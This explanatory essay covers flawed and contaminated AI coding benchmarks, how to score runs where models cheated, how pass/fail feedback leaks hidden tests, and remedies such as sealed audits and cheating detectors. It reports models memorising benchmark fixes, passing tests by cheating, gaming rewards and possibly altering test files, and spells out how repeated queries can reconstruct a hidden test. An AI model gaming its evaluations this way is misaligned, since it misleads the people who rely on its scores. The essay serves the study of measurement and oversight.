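In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real faults in open-source software, and their fixes are checked with tests they can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

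They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name the problem never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour the description left out. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

These percentages describe a deliberately difficult sample of the benchmark. The engineers found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full 500, and there may be more among the 362 they didn't audit. If solving those 82 requires inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%.

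The problems and their solutions are public, and some models had prior knowledge of them. OpenAI probed three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and got all three to reproduce original fixes or exact details of some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those problems added 6.2 percentage points to its score, about as much as the top score had risen in the previous six months.

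The two faults make each other worse. A test that rejects correct solutions penalises a model that reasons its way to an answer, while a model that has memorised the original fix can still pass. As fewer fairly tested problems remain unsolved, further gains in the score increasingly reflect memorisation. This loss of information at the top of the score range is decoupling, whereas tests that were too strict from the start are a measurement error.

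OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set, which classified 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. These figures may be compatible, since a broken task can still be solvable.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the best score on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of those tasks rejected every honest solution, a model submitting only honest solutions could score at most 70%. So either some of the broken tasks accept honest solutions, or models passed some of them by other means.

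### How to score a run that cheated

When researchers catch a model cheating, they have to decide how to score the run. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 50 succeed honestly, 20 pass by cheating and 30 fail. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% if the researchers exclude the 20 runs where it cheated.

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Its June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scores cheating.

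The range is so wide partly because a time horizon magnifies differences in success rates. Suppose success falls by 10 percentage points each time tasks double in length. If counting cheating as success adds 20 points at every length, the task length at which success falls to 50% doubles twice, making the horizon four times as long.

Someone who wants to know whether the model will get the work done should count cheating as failure. That may understate what the model can do, because it might have done some of those tasks without cheating. Dropping the runs where it cheated could leave a set of tasks that is too easy, because models may cheat mostly on tasks they can't do. It seems best to report the estimate under each rule, along with how often the model cheated.

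### How yes-or-no answers leak a hidden test

A hidden test can leak even if nobody sees its questions. Suppose it has 400 yes-or-no questions, and a program with no information about the subject submits random answer sheets. It receives only a pass or fail result for each, with a pass meaning a score above half. Sheets that pass are right on about 52% of the questions on average, and so are failed sheets with every answer reversed. The program then takes a majority vote across these sheets on each question, which adds up the small advantages.

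The vote is right on about 65% of the hidden questions after 100 sheets, 79% after 400, and 90% after 1,000. On new questions the program would still score 50%.

The tutor company would accidentally do a milder version of this if it kept every change that raised the tutor's score on the same 400 hidden questions. Even if it didn't build on earlier changes and just picked the best of 100 versions that each truly answer 50% of questions correctly, that version would appear about 6 points better by chance.

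In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and co-authors proposed the reusable holdout to slow this leak. The company keeps an open set of questions as well as the hidden one and scores each new version on both. If the two scores are close, it reports only the open score, which reveals very little about the hidden questions. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the hidden score with random noise added and counts that report towards a fixed limit. Once it reaches the limit, the company needs new hidden questions. This allows many more comparisons than reporting every hidden score, as long as few versions overfit the open set.

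### What a sealed audit can guarantee

A recent result sets a limit on how far measured progress can exceed real progress. It concerns compression progress, an old proposal to reward an AI agent whenever its model of the world gets better at predicting, and therefore compressing, what it observes. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, measure this by the fall in the agent's prediction error E on a fixed audit that the agent can't choose, change or inspect. The reward at step t is

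reward = E before the step − E after the step

When each step's reward is the drop in error, the intermediate errors cancel over many steps, and the total reward equals the starting error minus the final error. If the error goes from 40 to 30, back to 40 and down to 30 again, the rewards are 10, −10 and 10, and the total is 10. The agent therefore can't increase its total by forgetting and relearning. It could if the designer rewarded improvements and ignored setbacks, since the total would then be 20.

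A real audit uses a finite sample of questions. Let Δ be the largest difference between sampled error and true error for any version of the agent that could arise. The starting version can look at most Δ worse than it is, and the final version at most Δ better, so

measured progress ≤ true progress + 2Δ

The number of steps doesn't appear in this bound. But the number of versions that could arise does matter. For N versions fixed in advance and n questions, and an error rate between 0 and 1, Δ is at most √[ln(2N/δ)/(2n)] with probability 1 − δ. With 400 questions and 95% confidence, the allowance 2Δ works out as follows:

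| Versions that could arise | 2Δ, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 |
| 1 million | 30 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ (after 100 yes-or-no answers) | 60 |
| 2⁴⁰⁰ (every possible answer sheet) | 119 |

Each yes-or-no answer can double the number of possible results of the search, so 100 answers count as 2¹⁰⁰ versions. If a system can memorise the whole test, the bound is larger than the scoring scale and so guarantees nothing.

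Mittal and Gupta demonstrated this failure with a simulated attacker that requested 8,000 scores on a panel of 200 questions. Its measured progress exceeded its real progress by 3.24 units of prediction error, against a supposed limit of 1.64. The theorem still holds, because the formula gives 1.64 for 8,000 versions chosen in advance. The attacker chose each version after seeing earlier scores, so far more versions could have arisen. Scoring each query on a fresh random part of the panel cut the gap to 1.37. Rounding the scores, reporting only clear improvements and allowing a single query each cut it to zero, but releasing less information also hides small real gains.

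The guarantee covers prediction error on the audit's own questions. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that it doesn't ensure those questions measure what a company cares about. For example, an audit of how well the AI tutor predicts exam answers could be perfectly sealed and still not show whether students learn.

### Can reality be gamed?

In Mittal and Gupta's experiments, an agent scored on its own data stream, instead of on a sealed audit, appeared to make about 40 times as much progress as it really had. An agent that influences what goes into its test alters the check, even if every score is accurate. Other agents may alter the check more directly, by changing the test files or the records the check uses.

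Reddy M and Karmakar propose avoiding the whole problem by training on real outcomes, such as whether a program runs. They write that reality "is the unique reward function that cannot be gamed, only predicted". Human ratings, LLM judges and reward models, unlike real outcomes, are models of correctness, and a strong enough optimiser will find their errors.

The claim is mistaken because the record of an outcome is not the outcome itself. The program that had stored its answers did pass 97% of the visible compiler tests, and removing email verification did add sign-ups in Park and Choi's simulation. Both records were accurate, but they were too narrow to show whether the program compiled new code or whether the sign-ups came from real people.

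An agent may also influence the outcome it is supposed to predict. Suppose the company scores the tutor on its forecasts of whether each student will pass next month's test. The penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail). If each student has a 60% chance of passing, the best honest forecast is 0.6, and the average penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If the tutor teaches so badly that everyone fails, it can forecast 0 and receive no penalty. This scoring rule rewards honest forecasts only when the forecaster can't change the result.

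Reddy M and Karmakar concede much of this later in their paper. They warn that a system could make reality more predictable in harmful ways, attack the measuring equipment, delay results, or make claims only about easy cases. They argue that using real outcomes shifts the need for trust to a few components, such as the program that runs the tests and the rules for choosing what to test. They suggest hardening those components and rechecking a random share of results. None of the misleading programs they found had attacked the test equipment, but they don't expect this to last as systems become more capable.

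Their warning system also failed. They had predicted a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between the scorer's average error on freshly tested programs and how far its rewards exceeded real ones during training, but the correlation was 0.06. Real test results still worked better than an LLM judge's labels in their training runs. This supports the narrower claim that outcomes are better training evidence than opinions if the record of outcomes covers the goal and the agent can't tamper with it.

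### Remedies and their costs

Each of the usual remedies leaves some route open:

| Remedy | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh hidden tests | Expert time for every new set | Whatever the new tests also omit |
| Rotating between test sets | Several sets to maintain, and scores that are harder to compare | Slow leaks as the same sets return |
| Several unlike checks | More false alarms | Faults that all the checks miss |
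| Withholding scores from training | Training can't use the best evidence | Leaks through people's choice of versions |
| Limits on optimisation | Some real improvement lost | Checks that were poor from the start |

Writing good tests takes a lot of work. For SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and at least 82 of the 500 they kept were still faulty. Rotating test sets spreads that work out but doesn't reduce it. The sets must also be equally difficult, or the company will mistake higher scores on an easier set for progress.

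Combining different kinds of checks helps most when they fail on different cases. Belenky and colleagues trained one small detector on everything in an agent's run, including its written reasoning, and another on only the task, the agent's commands and their output. Of the 167 runs in which the agent cheated, the first detector caught 143 and the second caught 74. Together they caught 150, but the second added 43 false alarms among 333 honest runs. The researchers estimate very roughly that their detector is 10,000 times cheaper per run than an LLM judge, so running a second one costs almost nothing and most of the expense is in investigating the false alarms.

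Asking an agent to review its own work for signs of gaming takes even fewer resources, but it is unreliable. When Zhao and colleagues prompted agents to do this after each apparent improvement, gaming fell from 79% to 59% on the graphics-chip tasks but rose from 44% to 65% on a set of scheduling and packing problems.

Withholding a check from training works only if people also use it sparingly. If the company tests three equally good tutors on 400 hidden questions and picks the highest scorer, chance adds about 2 points to the winner's score. With 1,000 tutors, it adds about 8. Limiting optimisation, for example by stopping early, reduces this kind of error but doesn't make the test cover anything its author forgot to include.

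A company that wants to make many changes and still report its progress accurately would probably need the fewest questions if it used one hidden test during development and a fresh one at the end. By the formula above, reusing a single test for 100 yes-or-no decisions and keeping 2Δ to 5 points would take about 58,000 questions. A fresh test, used once to compare the first version with the last, would take about 3,500.
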